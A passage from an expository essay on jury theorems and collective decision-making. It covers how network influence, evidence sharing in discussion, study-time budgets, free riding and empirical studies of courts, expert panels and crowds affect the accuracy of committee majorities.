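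The three well-connected members all start out wrong with probability 1/27. When they do, a group of four needs only one wrong member for four of the seven opinions it considers to be wrong, and the whole group then turns wrong. This happens in about 80 per cent of the groups. The three switch to the correct alternative after the first round, because most people were initially right. But each misled group now has four wrong votes against the three correct ones, so it stays wrong, and in the next round the three follow the majority back to the wrong alternative.

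The committee is wrong in this way once in 27 decisions, so its accuracy approaches about 0.963 as it grows, whereas without discussion it would approach 1. This failure is mild compared with the effect of a dominant opinion leader. In another construction, which Mossel and colleagues credit to Berger, a group of at most 18 members can convert a committee of any size if they start out unanimous. With a competence of 0.6, 18 members would all start out wrong less than once in ten million decisions.

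The theorem also does not settle whether most real networks decide well. In an irregular network, hardly any two members have exactly interchangeable positions, so the smallest type usually has one member. Such a committee may still decide well, but we cannot establish that from the size of its types.

### Averaging estimates

A condition that is easier to check exists for members who average opinions instead of taking sides. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, consider people who each start with an independent, unbiased estimate of some quantity. In every round they replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to. If the network is connected and doesn't merely cycle, everyone ends up with the same number,

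final estimate = Σ sᵢ · (member i's first estimate),

where the weights sᵢ add up to 1. The weight sᵢ is member i's influence. It is high for people to whom other influential people listen, much as a search engine ranks a web page by the pages that link to it.

As a group grows, its final estimate approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence of any one member goes to zero. Otherwise, that member's private error never averages out. Golub and Jackson show that if attention is mutual and members weigh all their contacts equally, a member's influence is their share of all contacts. The largest share goes to zero in random networks and rings. It also goes to zero in a scale-free network of the kind in the simulations, because the biggest hub's number of contacts grows only about as fast as the square root of the membership.

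A group fails this condition if it has even one member whom everybody knows. If each other member knows this person and d others, the person's influence is 1/(d + 2), whatever the size of the group. With d = 8, that influence is one tenth.

A yes-or-no decision can tolerate more influence by one person than a numerical estimate can. Suppose each member has competence 0.6, starts at 1 if they favour the correct alternative and 0 if they don't, and votes for the correct alternative if the final average exceeds one half. The prominent person then counts like a solid bloc whose share of the seats equals their influence, so they can mislead a very large committee only if that influence is at least one sixth. With eight other contacts per member, their influence is below one sixth and limit accuracy is 1, even though the numerical estimate never settles on the truth. With three, their influence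 is one fifth, so they decide every vote and limit accuracy falls to 0.6.

Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it some weight, directly or through intermediaries. They prove that averaging finds the truth if and only if no group of bounded size keeps at least a fixed minimum of weight from everyone outside it as the society grows. They also find that the speed of agreement does not indicate whether the answer is right, since a society can agree quickly or slowly in either case.

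Golub and Jackson's test assumes that everyone starts with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where some members start without one. The weight of an informed member's estimate then depends on how many people are closer in the network to that member than to any other informed member, with well-connected people counting for more. If all members have equally many contacts, and one informed member is the nearest to 40 per cent of them, that member's estimate gets about 40 per cent of the weight. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that networks that pass the test may use only a fraction of the available information.

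### When members exchange evidence

In all these models, a member hears what others think but not why. The case for discussion is that members can also share their reasons. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models this as sharing and absorbing evidence. Each source of evidence yields a number, which is positive if it supports the first alternative and negative if it supports the second. The number has a mean of +1 if the first alternative is correct and −1 if the second is, with standard deviation σ. Members add up the numbers they know and vote according to the sign of the total, which is the best anyone could do with that evidence.

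With σ = 2, one source points the right way with probability 0.69. A member who knew all of S sources would be right with probability Φ(√S/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For five sources this is 0.868, and no committee with only those sources can do better, whatever its size and however long its discussion. Twenty sources would raise this limit to 0.987.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give two reasons why a committee falls short of the ceiling. Some sources are unknown to every member, and recruiting more members can bring them in. Other sources are known to some members but have too little effect on the vote, and discussion can spread them. If each member knows any given source with probability 0.2, the chance that nobody knows it is 13 per cent in a committee of nine and about 0.1 per cent in a committee of thirty. Adding members beyond thirty therefore brings in almost no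 new evidence.

Their two jury theorems give conditions for a large committee to reach the ceiling, one without discussion and one with it. Without discussion, the committee reaches it if every member's probability of knowing each of five sources exceeds 0.871 by some fixed margin. More than half the members then know all five, since 0.871⁵ is about one half. Few real members are so well informed. With discussion, members can start with a probability of only 0.2, provided they absorb 85 per cent of what they hear and enough people keep contributing. Each member then ends up knowing a given source with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.88, so more than half again know all five.

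Incomplete discussion can make the majority worse. Suppose a very large committee consists of five equal groups, each knowing one of the five sources. The table compares no discussion, a discussion in which only the first source comes up and everyone learns it, and a full exchange.

| What members know | Average competence | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Their own source | 0.69 | about 0.825 |
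| Their own source and the first one | 0.75 | about 0.775 |
| All five sources | 0.868 | 0.868 |

When members discuss only the first source, most become more competent and none becomes less so, yet the majority is right less often. This happens because the first source now affects every vote, while each of the others affects a fifth of them. Every member still reasons perfectly, so the error comes from how the vote combines what they know. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as overcounting widespread evidence.

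To see how common such harm is, Dietrich and Spiekermann ran a million rounds of simulation for each of several settings, mostly with nine members and five sources. Discussion made the majority more accurate in every setting where members shared a good deal and treated all sources alike. It did harm in some settings of four kinds:

- members start with separate evidence that nobody else has;
- they share very little but absorb very well;
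- some evidence is much easier to share than the rest;
- some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

In all four, overcounting caused the harm. The first kind is essentially Condorcet's own setting. Nine members with one separate source each have a majority accuracy of 0.89, against a ceiling of 0.93, so discussion can add little and may lead the group to overcount some sources. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this artificial starting point has made discussion look less useful than it is. They recommend that everyone contribute substantially and that no evidence get special treatment, though some people may speak more than others. They offer this as a conjecture supported by simulations.

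Discussion also lets members combine their evidence, which counting their separate opinions cannot do. Suppose a committee must decide whether a political candidate is a moderate. One member has evidence that the candidate is far to the left, another has evidence that the candidate is far to the right, and each concludes that the candidate is extreme. Together, the two pieces of evidence suggest that the candidate is near the centre. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that sharing the evidence members already have never makes the problem of overlooking such combinations worse, as long as nobody forgets what they knew.

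A very large committee has trouble meeting the recommendation because few of its members can speak. Suppose each speaker knows a given source with probability 0.2 and mentions half of what they know. The source then comes up more than 99 per cent of the time with fifty speakers, even if the other ten thousand members stay silent, but only 41 per cent of the time with five. With five speakers, an average of about two of the five sources reach the whole committee, and those two are overcounted however many people are listening.

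## Does a larger committee make its members less competent?

Members of a large committee have to share a budget and working hours as well as speaking time, and each member's effort matters less to the result as the committee grows. Most of the models so far keep competence the same at every size, unless the new members are less competent to begin with. If competence falls as a committee grows, the majority can become less accurate even if its members vote independently.

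### What Francis measured

Legislatures are an obvious place to look for this effect, because committees take up much of their members' limited time. *The Committee System* (O'Connor and Kebschull, 2017) describes a North Carolina legislator who sat on 13 standing committees, nine of which met every week.

Arrhenius and Markström claim that a large committee's competence depends crucially on its internal structure. They make the claim in one sentence, without figures, and cite a 1982 article by the political scientist Wayne Francis on legislative committee systems, optimal committee size and the costs of decision-making.

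*State Legislative Committee Systems in the United States, 1981* (Francis, 1985) contains legislators' answers to a postal questionnaire sent to 66 randomly chosen members of every state house and 33 of every state senate. Legislators described how their committees were managed, how efficient they were and what problems they had, and rated the performance of the committees they served on. These answers are opinions, so they cannot be used to work out how often a committee was right.

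*The Legislative Committee Game* (Francis, 1989) draws on a survey of over two thousand legislators, committee assignments from all fifty states and a closer study of two legislatures. Leaders mostly give members the committees they ask for, members sponsor bills that are likely to go to their own committees, and committees defer to one another. Majority-party legislators prefer this arrangement to decisions by the party caucus because more bills pass, which makes them more satisfied. But the arrangement is inefficient, which adds to the number of days legislators must spend in the state capital each year. Francis relates this inefficiency to the number of committee assignments and to how well the committees' jurisdictions fit what legislators want.

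These are measures of cost and satisfaction, which can improve while accuracy falls. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter on collective choice, notes that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only the cost of reaching a decision matters. Francis's book also deals with how a whole legislature divides its work among committees, not with the structure inside one large committee. The data therefore support the claim that the organisation of a large assembly affects what its decisions cost and how content its members are, which is a weaker claim than Arrhenius and Markström's.

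Related research doesn't answer this question. Martorano (2007), in *Leaders, Committees and Political Parties*, finds only a few studies that relate committee rules to committee performance and describes their results as mixed. *Effects of Structural Change in Legislative Committee Systems on Their Performance* (1982) follows five state chambers over twelve years and finds that structural changes most affected how committees screened and shaped bills. That finding provides little evidence about whether the bills were right.

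### Sharing out a fixed number of hours

Karotkin and Paroush had already looked for the best committee size when members' competence declines as the committee grows. Arrhenius and Markström's model explains the decline. People learn about a question between joining a committee and voting on it, and a fixed salary budget pays for a limited number of hours of learning, so members of a larger committee get fewer hours each.

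Each member starts with a competence of ½ and reaches ½ + ct after studying for a time t, up to a maximum of 1, where c is the member's learning rate. The budget allows a total study time T, split equally, so each of the n members gets T/n. Votes are independent.

Let a person working alone learn at rate 1, so that their competence is ½ + T. Three members who learn at rate c each reach p = ½ + cT/3, and their majority accuracy is

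3p² − 2p³ = ½ + cT/2 − 2c³T³/27.

When T is small, the last term is negligible. Three members then beat one only if c/2 exceeds 1, so they must learn more than twice as fast as the person working alone.

The same reasoning works for a committee of any size n. When p is near one half, majority accuracy rises with p at the rate given earlier, about √(2n/π), but each member gets only 1/n of the time. The committee's accuracy therefore grows with T at a rate of about c√(2/(nπ)), which exceeds 1 only if c is greater than √(nπ/2).

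In the table, the budget is just enough to bring one person to a competence of 0.8. The middle columns assume that committee members learn no faster than someone working alone. The last column gives the learning rate at which the committee would do as well as one person when T is small.

| Members | Competence of each | Majority accuracy | Learning rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1 |
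| 3 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.611 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 0.543 | 0.593 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 0.520 | 0.563 | 4.8 |
| 101 | 0.503 | 0.524 | 12.6 |

With equal learning rates, splitting the hours among more members makes the majority steadily less accurate, and its accuracy approaches one half. Each member's margin above one half shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is too fast to meet Berend and Paroush's condition.

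Faster learning can give a committee an advantage that disappears as the budget grows. If three members each learn 2.25 times as fast as a single person, their majority is right more often than that person when the budget is small. The single person catches up at about T = 0.385, where both are right 88 per cent of the time, and is always right at T = 0.5, where the committee is still wrong about 4 per cent of the time. If the three learn at least three times as fast, the committee never falls behind, because each member is at least as competent as the single person.

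Arrhenius and Markström also ask how much total time a committee needs to reach a given accuracy. With equal learning rates, three members need about twice as many hours in total as one person to reach an accuracy of 0.8, and 101 members need about 14 times as many. As the committee grows, the total hours needed increase without limit if the learning rate stays below the critical value, level off if it equals that value, and fall if it is higher.

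Sometimes a committee is limited by its deadline rather than its wage bill. Each member can then study for the same length of time whatever the committee's size, so adding members helps, as in Condorcet's theorem. When little time is available, a lone expert can still beat three ordinary members by learning more than 1.5 times as fast as they do, or seven by learning more than about 2.2 times as fast. For a large committee of n members, the factor is about √(2n/π), which is about eight for 101 members.

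A limit on individual competence also favours the larger committee, if it has enough hours for study. Suppose nobody can exceed a competence of 2/3, however long they study. A committee of three members who have all reached that limit is right with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. A committee of 101 such members is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it needs 101 times as many hours as one person to bring every member to the limit.

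### What members gain from one another

On a fixed budget, a larger committee can therefore do better than a smaller one only if membership itself makes people learn faster. Arrhenius and Markström describe a committee planning a railway bridge over a gorge. Its members include a geologist, an explosives expert, a railway engineer and someone in charge of the budget. The engineer learns some geology that stays useful after the project. The engineer can also rule out designs that the geologist knows to be infeasible, an advantage that mostly disappears when the committee dissolves. Both effects make the engineer more competent on the committee's question.

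Members can also divide up the fact-finding. In *An Informational Rationale for Restrictive Amendment Procedures*, Gilligan and Krehbiel treat legislative committees as a way for the parent body to get costly information efficiently through specialisation. Arrhenius and Markström point to the Polymath projects, online collaborations between mathematicians. The first began on Timothy Gowers's blog, solved the problem he had proposed and led to two papers.

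Varied backgrounds probably help most at the start, when each member has something to tell the others. Arrhenius and Markström illustrate this with three members whose competence after a time t is ½ + t^0.55, which rises steeply and then flattens. A person working alone learns at a steady rate of 1. A time budget that brings the single person's accuracy to 0.6 brings the committee's to about 0.72, and the single person overtakes the committee only at an accuracy of about 0.94. This supports variety more directly than a comparison of committees with the same average competence, because here variety itself raises competence. The curve is an assumption, though, and Arrhenius and Markström say that empirical research must establish which curves real committees follow.

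The required learning rates seem less demanding when compared with perfect cooperation. If n members could split the research into n parts and then absorb all the results instantly, each would learn n times as fast as someone working alone. Three members need two thirds of that ideal rate to break even, while 101 members need only an eighth.

But absorbing a hundred colleagues' findings takes time. Arrhenius and Markström expect that, beyond some size, each new member will add less to the learning rate than the one before, unless the committee has the organisation and infrastructure to keep everyone in touch. Members who rely on the same findings will also tend to be right or wrong together, as they do after discussion. If the average correlation is 0.1, a committee of 101 is equivalent to about nine independent votes, so its majority gains much less from each improvement in competence. By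 the usual normal approximation, its members would have to learn about 42 times as fast as a single person, rather than 12.6 times.

Contact between members can also hold them back. In one of Arrhenius and Markström's simulations, one of four voters keeps learning independently, while each of the others moves towards the average competence of those close to their own level. If the first voter learns at a moderate pace, the others gradually improve too. If the first voter learns twice as fast, they soon become too competent to influence the others, whose competence settles just above one half. Even if the first voter becomes infallible, the four-person majority, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right only about 69 per cent of the time. The models are deliberately simple, and the result depends on people learning only from near equals.

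### Low competence or correlation?

Very large groups are not close to infallible, and Arrhenius and Markström suggest that this may be because competence is much closer to one half in large groups than in small ones, since communication takes a lot of effort and people learn slowly. This could replace or add to the usual explanation, which is that members' errors are strongly correlated.

A committee of 10,001 that is right 69 per cent of the time could consist of independent members with competence 0.5025, or of much more competent members who share a source. The size of its majorities would help distinguish the two cases. If the members were independent with competence 0.5025, the share of correct votes would almost always stay within two percentage points of one half. If they had competence 0.6 and their votes had a correlation of 0.1, that share would have a standard deviation of more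 than 15 percentage points.

If a million people voted independently with competence near one half, a 55 to 45 result would be practically impossible. Such results are common, which counts against low competence as the whole explanation for national electorates. Low competence may still be part of the explanation, because it makes correlation more harmful, as in the opinion-leader model. Arrhenius and Markström also suspect that distance used to keep local communities fairly independent, which partly made up for low competence, and that mass media and rapid communication have weakened that independence.

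### Paying for each evaluator

Cost limits the size of a committee even when competence doesn't fall. Sah and Stiglitz remark that if evaluations cost nothing, an organisation could easily select projects without error. *Collective decision making and the limits on the organization's size* (1990) treats the number of decision-makers, their quality and their time as inputs to a decision, like the inputs to a firm's production. It shows that general forces offset the incentive to keep expanding.

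Libby and Glass (2010), in *The Calculus of Committee Composition*, put a price on errors as well as on evaluators. The expected total cost of a decision is

(number of judges × cost per judge) + (probability of an error × cost of an error).

Let R be the cost of an error divided by the cost of a judge. Two more judges are worth paying for if they raise the probability that the majority is right by more than 2/R. Condorcet's growth formula gives this increase. In Libby and Glass's example, R is 55, so two more judges must add more than about 3.6 percentage points. The table applies this test to independent judges who decide by majority.

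| Competence | Cheapest number of judges |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 1 |

Libby and Glass call it a paradox that better judges can justify a larger panel. Going from five judges to seven raises the majority's chance of being right by 3.7 percentage points if competence is 0.70, but by only 3.5 if it is 0.65. The best panel size is largest at intermediate competence, because judges who are close to guessing add too little to be worth their fee and nearly perfect judges leave few errors to correct. *Information Acquisition in Committees*, which models members who have to be induced to gather information, likewise finds that the best size does not simply rise or fall with the accuracy of that information.

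Higher stakes justify more judges, but the number of judges grows much more slowly than the stakes. If judges vote independently with competence 0.6, the panel that minimizes the combined cost of judges and expected errors has about 75 members when an error costs a thousand times as much as a judge, and about 370 when it costs a million times as much. Cost alone would therefore keep most committees far smaller than an electorate.

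The method can also be used in reverse to estimate what each member of an existing panel costs, assuming the panel is the best size. Three judges score a boxing match. Libby and Glass found that in 2006 a judge agreed with the majority 95 per cent of the time, and they used this figure as a measure of competence. On that measure, three judges are the cheapest panel for a $100,000 prize if each costs between $305 and $2,138, and one boxing organisation paid $1,200. For a million-dollar prize it paid $2,000, which would justify five judges. Agreement with the majority overstates competence if judges make the same mistakes, so the match with actual fees is weaker evidence than it looks.

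Their estimate of how competent research grant reviewers are depends heavily on the assumed cost of an error. They assume that ten reviewers, at $20 each per proposal, is the best number. The implied competence is then 87 to 89 per cent if a wrong decision wastes the whole of a $400,000 grant, but 67 to 69 per cent if it wastes 1 per cent of the grant.

### Leaving the work to others

Members often bear the burden of becoming informed themselves, and they have less reason to take it on in a large committee. Suppose each member loses 1 unit if the decision is wrong and 0.001 units by studying the question. Members who study are right with probability 0.6, and those who don't study vote by coin toss, so they are right with probability 0.5. A member's vote matters only if the others split evenly, so studying raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.1 times the probability of an even split.

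If everyone else in a committee of 101 studies, the other 100 votes split evenly 1.03 per cent of the time. Studying then gains a member 0.00103, which just covers the cost, so everyone studies. In a larger committee, even splits are rarer and the gain would no longer cover the cost if everyone studied, so members don't always study. The table shows the outcome when all members study with the same probability and no member can gain by changing that probability.

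| Members | Members who study, on average | Average competence | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 101 | 0.600 | about 0.98 |
| 1,001 | about 215 | 0.521 | about 0.91 |
| 5,001 | about 174 | 0.503 | about 0.69 |
| 10,001 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

In the largest committee, even if every other member voted by tossing a coin, one member's vote would change the result too rarely to justify the effort of becoming more competent. Members therefore skip that effort, which economists call free riding. The votes are independent throughout, so the loss of accuracy comes entirely from lower competence.

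If members can abstain, 101 of the 10,001 can study and vote while the rest stay out. Accuracy is then 0.98 again, and nobody gains by changing their behaviour. The lower accuracy in the table therefore comes from the noise that uninformed votes add, as well as from the lack of effort. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) reports a related result from Martinelli (2007) that if members cannot abstain and information always costs at least some fixed amount, nobody in a large enough electorate acquires any.

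### How much harm does an oversized committee do?

Koriyama and Szentes argue that free riding makes committees that are too large only slightly worse than the best ones. In their model, everyone in a population of N people wants the same decision. Some of them form a committee, and each member decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to pay c for one independent signal about the correct alternative. The committee then pools all the signals and makes the best decision based on them.

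Let g(n) be one person's expected benefit from an extra signal when the committee already has n. In a committee of k members, everyone is willing to acquire a signal if c is below g(k − 1). Since g falls as signals accumulate, there is a largest committee size, k*, at which all members acquire one. In any larger committee, some members acquire no signal or do so only with some probability. Koriyama and Szentes prove that the best size is either k* or k* + 1.

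Their main theorem is that every committee above the best size produces more welfare than a committee two members below the best size, whichever equilibrium the larger committee reaches. Welfare means the population's total benefit minus the cost of the signals.

In the numerical example, N is 100 and a single signal is right 84 per cent of the time. A signal costs about one 4,200th of what an error costs each person on average. In committees of up to eleven, every member pays for a signal, and the best committee size is twelve. If all 100 people serve and each pays with the same probability, that probability is about 13.5 per cent. The committee of 100 buys more signals on average than the committee of eleven, but the number varies and is occasionally very low. The committee of 100 is wrong about 5.3 times in 10,000 decisions, compared with 4.6 times for the committee of eleven and 7.8 for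 a committee of ten.

The result depends on the committee pooling its members' signals, which gives each signal its proper weight and keeps members who acquired none from adding noise. A plain majority vote with coin tossers, as in the previous table, does neither. Koriyama and Szentes defend the assumption of pooling on the grounds that members with common aims have no reason to hide what they know. This is plausible for a hiring committee, but much less so for thousands of people who can only vote yes or no.

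The theorem also requires the value of additional signals to fall quickly, meaning that the ratio g(n + 1)/g(n) increases with n. This condition holds in the example, where signals vary in strength, but fails for equally reliable yes-or-no signals, the kind in Condorcet's theorem. If both alternatives are initially equally likely and both errors are equally costly, a second such signal has no value because it can at most produce a tie, but a third does have value.

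A committee can do almost as well as the best committee and still do much worse than it would if all its members did their share. People deciding whether to acquire a signal count only their own benefit and ignore that of the other 99. In the example, society would do best with 20 signals, which would cut the error rate from 4.6 in 10,000 to about four in a million, a rate that no committee of volunteers reaches at any size.

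Economists have looked for ways to make members work harder. Koriyama and Szentes mention research in which the best procedure commits the committee to a worse decision after some combinations of signals, because this threat keeps members investing in information. They doubt that a committee with common aims could hold itself to such a rule. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, study payments to members who can improve their accuracy at an increasing cost. They conclude that a committee is most likely to choose correctly if it is small.

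Whether a very large committee can overcome free riding depends on how much its members must give up to become slightly better informed. Martinelli showed in 2006 that if members can become slightly more accurate with almost no effort, the committee's accuracy can approach 1 as it grows, even though each member invests very little. Koriyama and Szentes object that getting any information usually takes a fixed amount of money or time. A newspaper reader has to buy the paper before learning anything from it, and a juror has to sit through the trial even without paying attention.

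Outsiders who supply information can further weaken members' incentive to investigate. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025), a lobbyist provides evidence to a committee whose members could also investigate for themselves. Enough evidence from the lobbyist stops any member from investigating, and the amount needed is the same under every voting procedure. The members then all depend on the same source, which has its own interest in the decision.

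## What do studies of real groups show?

To test these models on a real committee, a researcher has to know how each member voted and which alternative was correct. Courts and legislatures publish their votes, but there is usually no independent record of the right answers. Researchers who run experiments with quiz questions know the right answers, but they mostly study small groups of strangers.

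### Nine justices, about two votes

Kaniovski and Leech (2009), in *A behavioral power index*, measured how strongly votes depend on one another in the US Supreme Court, where nine justices decide by majority. They studied three fixed sets of nine justices, each from the era of a different chief justice. They kept only cases with a single legal issue in which all nine voted, and counted a vote as a yes if it favoured the party that petitioned the court.

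| Bench | Cases | Average correlation between votes | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | 416 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| Burger | 1,110 | 0.39 | 2.21 |
| Rehnquist | 683 | 0.50 | 1.79 |

The last column compares the variance of the share of yes votes with that of independent voters. By this measure, the share among nine justices varies about as much as it would among two independent voters. Correlations between individual pairs vary widely around the averages. The correlation was 0.95 between Brennan and Warren on the Warren bench and −0.13 between Marshall and Rehnquist on the Burger bench. Nine yes-or-no votes can combine in 512 ways, but fewer than a tenth of these combinations occurred on the Warren bench.

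The result depends on the measure. Kaniovski and Leech mention that Sirovich applied information theory to part of the Rehnquist data and got 4.68 "ideal" justices. They also cite voting records from Canada's Supreme Court, the EU Council of Ministers and the United Nations, where some splits are likewise far more common than others, but they give no effective numbers for these bodies.

### Agreement is not shared error

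These figures measure how often justices agree, not how often they are right. A high correlation between votes is compatible with no correlation at all between errors. Suppose the petitioner deserves to win half the time, and each justice is independently right with probability p, whichever side deserves to win. Two justices then both vote yes with probability ½p² + ½(1 − p)². Subtracting ¼ and dividing by ¼, the variance of a single vote, gives a correlation of

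(2p − 1)².

If each justice is right with probability 0.854, the correlation between two justices' votes is 0.5, the figure for the Rehnquist bench. But a majority of nine such justices would be right 99.5 per cent of the time, because they agree only through their shared ability to recognise which side should win.

The differences between pairs show that the right answer can't be the only thing linking the votes. If it were, the correlation between any two justices would be the product of two numbers, one for each justice. Multiplying the correlations of two pairs would then give the same result after the pairs swapped partners. On the Burger bench, the correlation was 0.81 between Brennan and Marshall and 0.75 between Burger and Rehnquist, which gives a product of 0.61. It was 0.00 between Brennan and Burger and −0.13 between Marshall and Rehnquist, which gives a product of zero. The other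 link was most plausibly a shared legal or political outlook. The court therefore had blocs, but we can't tell from its voting record which bloc was right more often, or how often the majority was right.

### Why experts agree

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) explains agreement between experts who estimate a number. In its model, each expert takes a weighted average of cues, such as medical tests or economic indicators, and adds some random error. Experts can agree closely even if they use entirely different cues, if the cues are correlated. Suppose there are eight cues, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and one expert averages the first four while another averages the rest. If neither makes random errors, their estimates have a correlation of 0.8. Over most of the range that Broomell and Budescu examined, the correlation between cues affected agreement more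 than the similarity of the experts' weights did.

In a test of the model, 16 self-described baseball experts judged the worth of players from four or five statistics. The experts worked in four groups with different sets of statistics. The model predicted average correlations of 0.72, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.60, and the observed correlations were 0.66, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.61. The fit is good, but the groups were tiny, and the predictions used weights and error rates estimated from the same people's judgments.

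Accurate experts' estimates must agree to some extent because they all track the truth. If each expert's estimates have a correlation of v with the truth and their errors are otherwise unrelated, two experts' estimates have a correlation of v², which is 0.64 when v = 0.8. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economics. If two economists had v = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.82, their estimates would still have a correlation of 0.5 after controlling for the truth, so they would share a good deal of error.

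Broomell and Budescu compare agreement with a lower benchmark, 2v² − 1, which is 0.28 in this example. This is the lowest possible agreement between two experts, and they reach it only if their errors are exactly opposite. Agreement above that level therefore doesn't prove that experts share errors.

### Size and diversity in state forecasting panels

Revenue forecasts are unusual among the decisions of real panels because their accuracy can be checked later. Krause and Douglas (2013), in *Organizational Structure and the Optimal Design of Policymaking Panels*, studied the official revenue forecasts that commissions in 26 American states set from 1987 to 2008. Such panels typically have three to nine members, who differ in party, in how they got their seats and in whether they represent the governor, the legislature or another office.

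Krause and Douglas found a trade-off between size and diversity. Making a large panel more diverse reduced its accuracy much more than making a small panel less diverse did. They attribute this to the trouble members of a large, diverse panel have combining what they know. They judged the panels in New York, Kansas and three other states too large and diverse, and those in Florida, Massachusetts and six others too small and uniform.

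The jury theorems leave out this cost of coordination because they assume members only vote. In those models, diversity that lowers the correlation between members makes a large committee more accurate. The forecasts are not evidence against this, since the panels agree on a number instead of counting separate votes. States also choose their own panels, so other differences between states may explain part of the pattern.

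Krause and Douglas suggest giving members longer terms, so that they come to trust one another, and having them rely only on information from the panel's independent staff. The second change would make coordination easier, but it would also make the staff a shared source whose mistakes no member could correct.

Each member may also do less work in a larger group, as the free-riding models predict. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, 47 online teams of one to 32 people mapped a crisis, and people in teams put in less effort than people working alone. The teams did not decide by majority, so the experiment tests whether people put in less effort in groups, but not how that affects a vote.

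### Easy and hard questions

Most real committees are small. Galesic (2017) lists typical sizes of 6 to 15 for juries, 5 to 12 for central bank boards and 20 to 40 for parliamentary committees. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, uses simulations and mathematics to show that a moderate size is often best for a group that faces both easy and hard questions. The Santa Fe Institute says that around five to seven randomly chosen members is best for decisions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms.

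The growth formula from Condorcet's proof shows how the best committee size depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose members vote independently on each question and are right with probability 0.8 on easy ones and 0.4 on hard ones.

| Members | Half the questions easy | Nine in ten easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.630 | 0.880 |
| 17 | 0.598 | 0.918 |
| 101 | about 0.51 | about 0.90 |
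| Limit | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If half the questions are easy, a committee of five is the most accurate. If nine in ten are easy, the best size is 17, though an unlimited committee's accuracy would be less than two percentage points lower.

In *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), Galesic recommends moderately sized groups for experts who face mostly easy tasks and a few difficult ones. The advice is sound under these assumptions, but judging by the table, the benefit can be small. The benefit to a particular committee depends on how often its members do worse than chance, which can't be learned from the simulations.

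### A thousand people in groups of five

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested discussion in subgroups with a live audience of 5,180 people. Everyone first answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, on their own. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and everyone answered all eight again. The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete data.

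The average of four group answers had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. The error of an average consists of a bias that people share and chance variation that shrinks as the number of people grows. With 1,400 people, almost no chance variation remains, so adding more people of the same kind could hardly have helped. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, though the evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.03). Answering twice explains little of the gain, because accuracy improved by less than 3 per cent on the questions that nobody discussed.

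Discussion also turned the groups into something like blocs, with answers moving closer together within each group and further apart between groups. Taking revised answers from people in different groups therefore gave an average error 26 per cent lower than taking the same number of answers from whole groups. This is direct evidence that adding a member with a new source can reduce error more than adding one who shares an existing source.

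The experiment doesn't contradict the modular-group model, in which subgroups of independent members lose information by passing on only their majority opinion. The groups of five did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, including the mean and the median, so they were probably doing more than counting opinions.

In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 500 people in online chatrooms of four. The average error of the groups' answers was 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' first answers. Groups did better when they broke a problem into parts, for example by estimating the number of floors in a tower and the height of each. This link was weak in the first study (the correlation between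 breaking problems into parts and error was −0.20). But in a second study, of 60 groups, instructing groups to work this way made them more accurate than instructing them to combine their first estimates.

### What averages can tell us about votes

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people for numerical estimates and let some of them revise after seeing, but not discussing, what others had answered. The estimates became more alike, but the group's collective error did not shrink. The true value tended to end up near the edge of the range of answers, and people grew more confident without good reason. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces these results with a mathematical model and concludes that whether influence helps or harms depends on how varied and how accurate the estimates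 are at the start.

These results do not apply directly to majority votes. If people vote on whether a quantity exceeds some threshold, each vote depends only on which side of the threshold the person's estimate falls. Suppose five people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 250, 500 and 800 metres tall. The average is 370, within 50 metres of the truth, but three of the five would wrongly vote that the tower is no taller than 300 metres. If everyone then moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 235, 285, 310, 435 and 585. The average is unchanged, but the majority is now right. If the tower were really 290 metres tall, the majority would have been right at first and the same change would make it wrong.

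Discussion or imitation makes people's answers more dependent on one another, but whether it also makes the majority more accurate has to be tested with votes.

### Voting one after another

Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two answers to questions about art, history, geometry and other subjects. In one condition people answered independently, and in the other they answered in turn and could see how many people had already chosen each answer.

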